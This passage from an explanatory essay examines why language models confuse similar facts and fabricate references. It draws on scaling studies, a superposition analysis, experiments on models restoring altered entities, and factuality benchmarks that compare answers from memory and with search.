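Eyewitnesses in Lindsay and Johnson's study made fewer errors when they had to say where they had learned of each object. Asking a language model "Where did you learn that?" would help in the same way only if its weights kept some link between a fact and the documents that contained it.

There is little reason to expect a model to identify the source of a claim reliably. In Ranjan and colleagues' tests, models often misjudged who had supplied a word, even though the words came from the same conversation. A model can also invent a source or name a real but irrelevant one, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Karpathy's paper, so any citation it gives needs checking too.

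The second claim can still be informative. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Ayush Agrawal and colleagues repeatedly asked models who had written the works they cited, and the models tended to give inconsistent authors for references that did not exist. This check should work best for catching invented sources. It may miss a mix-up, because a model that attributes Solberg's birthplace to a real article about Solheim may name that article's author correctly every time.

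To test source cues fairly, researchers would need to teach a model competing facts from labelled documents, then ask about those facts with and without requesting the source. The labels must not reveal the answers. None of the studies above made this comparison, so they do not show whether the request itself improves recall.

A different remedy is to give the model an actual document, so that the deciding fact is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall it from its weights. This nearly eliminated errors in the comparison of Witten with Einstein. It works only if the document is about the right person and the model consults it. When shubhamg made a search tool optional, Opus 4.8 seldom used it.

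## Whether larger models make fewer of these errors

If larger models kept similar facts apart on their own, checks and search tools would matter less with each generation. Larger models recall more facts, but we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether interference has declined. A model can recall more and make fewer errors overall while a larger share of those errors comes from confusing similar facts.

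### Accuracy, errors and intrusions

Here is an invented example. Models of three sizes answer 1,000 questions like the one about Ingrid Solberg's birthplace, and each question has one competitor, such as Astrid Solheim. The models never decline to answer. Each gets any given fact right with probability k. When it gets the target wrong but would have got the competitor right, it gives the competitor's answer 30% of the time. If the two facts are independent, then

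intrusions per question = 0.3 × k × (1 − k)

intrusions as a share of errors = 0.3 × k

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Intrusions | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (k = 0.2) | 200 | 800 | 48 | 6% |
| Medium (k = 0.5) | 500 | 500 | 75 | 15% |
| Large (k = 0.9) | 900 | 100 | 27 | 27% |

The large model makes an eighth as many errors as the small one, but the share of its errors that are intrusions is more than four times as high. A model can give Solheim's birthplace as Solberg's only if it has learned Solheim's birthplace, and the small model seldom has. Cheang and colleagues' results for Llama 3 hint at this, since its errors drew on stored associations mainly when the questions were about well-known people.

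The result depends on the 30%, which measures how readily a model produces a competitor instead of the right answer. If it fell to 5% in the large model, only about 5 of that model's 100 errors would be intrusions, a smaller share than in the small model. Researchers would have to measure that percentage to find out whether size reduces interference, but studies of size have mostly measured k.

### Size, frequency and recall

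Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the research catalogue OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. A program called SourceVerify scored 8,913 references by comparing their title, authors, year, venue and identifier with those of real publications. They multiplied each reference's score by its relevance to get a quality score from 0 to 1. In a check of 288 references, the program agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of ratings and never accepted a fabricated reference. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, but the other authors ran that check.

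Their reasoning resembles the linear memory, where a right answer has to outscore the cross-talk from other facts. They assume that the signal for a fact grows with its frequency in training. Random overlaps shrink as a model gains dimensions, so a larger model should have a lower noise floor, and it should recall a fact when the signal rises above that floor. The ratio of signal to noise becomes a sum once they take logarithms, and a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, turns the sum into a score:

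quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic, which stands in for its frequency in the training text. The coefficients come from 16 dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. For two of the topics, the formula gives:

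| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Making a model ten times larger has the same effect in this formula as giving the topic about 1,650 times as many works.

Model size alone explains 42% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%. Within single families of models the figure is 74% to 94%, but those fits use only three to six models each. They also seem to use each model's average score, which removes the differences between topics. With average scores, size alone explains 79% of the variance even across all 16 models. Training clearly matters too, since Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61 and Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size, scored 0.45.

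Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. Among correctly recalled references, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B version. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and both figures are far outside the range of the data.

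The kind of error changed with size as well. The smallest models mostly filled in templates. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in all 24 topics, much as a model that doesn't know a birthplace may fall back on London. Larger Llama models less often produced references that SourceVerify could not match to anything:

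| Outcome | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verified | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| In between | 28% | 19% | 15% |
| Unverified | 42% | 18% | 13% |
| In-between cases as a share of all that were not fully verified | 40% | 51% | 54% |

The in-between group contains real papers with a wrong detail and doubtful cases that a person has to judge. Larger models produced these references less often, but they made up a larger share of the faulty ones, as in the invented example. They are not necessarily conflations, because a wrong co-author might come from a similar paper or have no specific source, and the study did not check which.

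The fitted formula has no term for confusion between similar papers. A model that never confused two papers but failed to learn the rare ones could produce the same curve. S is also hard to interpret, because a topic with more works may be more familiar to the model but also has more papers that could be confused with one another. Recall improved with S in 37 of the 38 models, so any harm from the additional similar papers was smaller than the benefit of familiarity. But the models could list any ten papers, including only those they recalled most reliably. Asking who wrote one particular paper would be a harder test.

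### Wider models, smaller overlaps

The claim that larger models have a lower noise floor rests partly on *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). They examined the last matrix in a language model, which contains a direction for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each token by comparing its direction with the hidden state. In four families of models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between these directions was roughly proportional to 1/width, where width is the number of dimensions in the hidden state.

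Overlap shrinks slowly as models grow. Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters grows as width to the power 2.52. By that estimate, a model with ten times the parameters is about 2.5 times as wide, and its typical overlap is 37% smaller. They also note that models above 70 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly by adding layers, which does not increase width.

Some features can also overlap heavily even when the average overlap is small. Liu and colleagues trained small networks, adapted from Elhage and colleagues' toy models, on features that differed in frequency. When the networks represented all of the features, the common ones ended up nearly perpendicular to one another. A space of m dimensions could fit about m²/2 features this way, and the rarer features beyond that number overlapped more. Doubling the width makes room for four times as many, so widening a model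 should reduce the larger overlaps roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common of the remaining features. This fits the finding that larger models recall less-cited papers.

The features in these networks occurred independently, so the experiment shows how networks pack unrelated features together. It can't show how a network represents similar concepts, such as two glaciologists who share most of their features.

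### Memory that overrides the text

A larger model's better memory can cause interference when the task is to report what a text says. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, replaced names and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with false ones, then asked eight models, all now old, to summarise or rephrase the texts. They counted how often the models replaced the false entity with the original.

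They made the replacements in two ways. One added random noise to an entity's embedding and chose the nearest word, which might turn Einstein into Bohr. The other asked a language model for a different entity of the same type, such as Newton for Einstein. In summaries, the models restored the original at these rates:

| Model | Noise in the embedding | Replacement by a language model |
|---|---|---|
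| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 2.1% |

The rates are low partly because most summaries left out both versions of an entity. If we count only cases where at least one version appeared, Llama 3.1 8B restored the original 20% of the time with the first method, compared with 6% for the 1B model. With the second method, the figures were 6.5% and 4.7%. The effect of size is therefore clear only for the first method, which replaces even a name of several words with a single token. Some of the resulting names may look like typos, and a more capable model may simply be correcting them.

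A model can restore a true fact only if it has learned it, so larger models have more facts to restore. This error is a form of proactive interference, but it does not show that larger models are worse at telling two people apart. Factors other than size also affect the rate. OpenAI's o4-mini restored 7.7% of originals under the first method and o1 only 3.9%, though the names suggest that o4-mini is the smaller model. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved the rates at which they restored originals.

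### Why the findings on size seem to conflict

Zhang and colleagues found that overshadowing increased with size in models they trained on synthetic facts, but Hu, Cao and colleagues found that moderate overlaps between facts became rarer in larger models, although a few pairs still overlapped completely. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests with streams of values, size predicted how well a model resisted retroactive interference but hardly predicted its resistance to proactive interference.

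Much of the conflict disappears if we separate random overlap from overlap that comes from shared features. Widening a model shrinks random overlap, but two glaciologists who share eight of their ten features still have keys that overlap by 0.8. A larger model can separate them only by learning more about what distinguishes them. If it knew 20 features of each woman and they shared 12, the overlap would fall to 0.6. Larger models do learn more about obscure subjects, so this may well happen, but nobody has measured it for pairs of similar people. The pairs that stayed fully overlapped in Hu, Cao and colleagues' study are poor evidence either way, because their names end in the same token.

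In the overshadowing experiments, the frequent and rare statements had nearly identical wording, so they shared a large part that extra width could do little to remove. A larger model may also pick up the common pattern sooner, and training stopped before the models had fully learned the exceptions. This would be compatible with Smith and colleagues' results. Larger models can recall more facts, but they may give the default answer more firmly for facts they still can't recall. Model size may also matter less than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues trained their larger models for more updates than the smaller ones.

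The streams of values test something different, because the model has to find the right value by its position in the prompt. Smaller overlaps between stored facts would not help. Larger models may be better at using the first value's position near the beginning, while the last value is hard to tell from the one before it. That would explain why size helps with questions about the first value but not the last, but it is a guess, since the study did not look inside the models.

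On this reading, larger models should make almost no mix-ups between unrelated things and fewer that involve moderately rare facts, but improve least on pairs that share almost everything. A direct test would compare intrusions with matched controls at each size in one family of models trained on the same text. None of the studies of model size did this. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on the *Seinfeld* question can't replace that test, because Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes and much else may have changed between them.

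### What current models get wrong

The company Artificial Analysis tests leading models on difficult factual questions without search or other tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test, with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident. Three scores keep wrong answers apart from refusals:

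accuracy = right / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / all questions not answered fully correctly

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Any two of these scores give the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly. The 2025 rows below come from Jackson and colleagues, and the 2026 rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as it stood around the start of November. The figures are rounded:

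| Model | Year | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, which left far more questions without a full answer. Fable 5.1 got about the same share wrong as Haiku 4.5 had a year earlier, despite answering far more questions correctly. The years are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, and added new ones in October.

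Accuracy on the original test still rose substantially within a year. The highest score was 39% in November 2025. By spring 2026, Artificial Analysis had recorded 57% for GPT-5.5, and Fable 5.1 reached 67% that autumn. The companies do not disclose most of these models' sizes, so we can't say how much of the gain came from more parameters rather than better data or training.

A newer model that answers more questions correctly may still guess often. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on these questions. But Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not get fully right.

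Whether a model declines to answer depends heavily on how its developer trained it. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in Artificial Analysis' autumn 2026 ranking on the original test, so it must have declined almost every question it could not answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that among models with published weights, larger ones tended to be more accurate but did not always have better net scores. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

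Training a model to decline to answer would reduce these errors only if it declined questions that it would otherwise answer with an intrusion. A model can be highly confident in an intrusion, so this training may remove mostly category guesses and leave intrusions as a larger share of the remaining errors. The benchmark cannot show whether this has happened, since it counts all wrong answers alike.

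### Reasoning and search

Reasoning time is separate from size, because the same model can write out more or fewer steps before it answers. It did not reliably improve the references in Smith and colleagues' study:

| Model | Quality without reasoning | Quality with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 (without) and R1 (with) | 0.75 | 0.63 |

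DeepSeek's two models have the same number of parameters but were trained differently. The reasoning runs also used the models' default settings, while the other runs always chose the most likely token, so the lower scores may not be due to reasoning. Reasoning also can't help much with listing references, because a model that hasn't stored a paper's authors can't deduce them. It can help more when the model has stored a fact that rules out the competitor, such as that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, and only has to retrieve it.

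Search reduces the need to have stored the fact at all. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three models from late 2025 on separate tests with and without it:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The gap between the best and worst of these models was 46 points when they answered from memory and 11 when they could search. The two tests used different questions, so the difference between the columns does not measure how much search improved any one answer. Still, the smaller gap with search suggests that differences in stored knowledge, including those that come from size, matter much less when a model can look things up.
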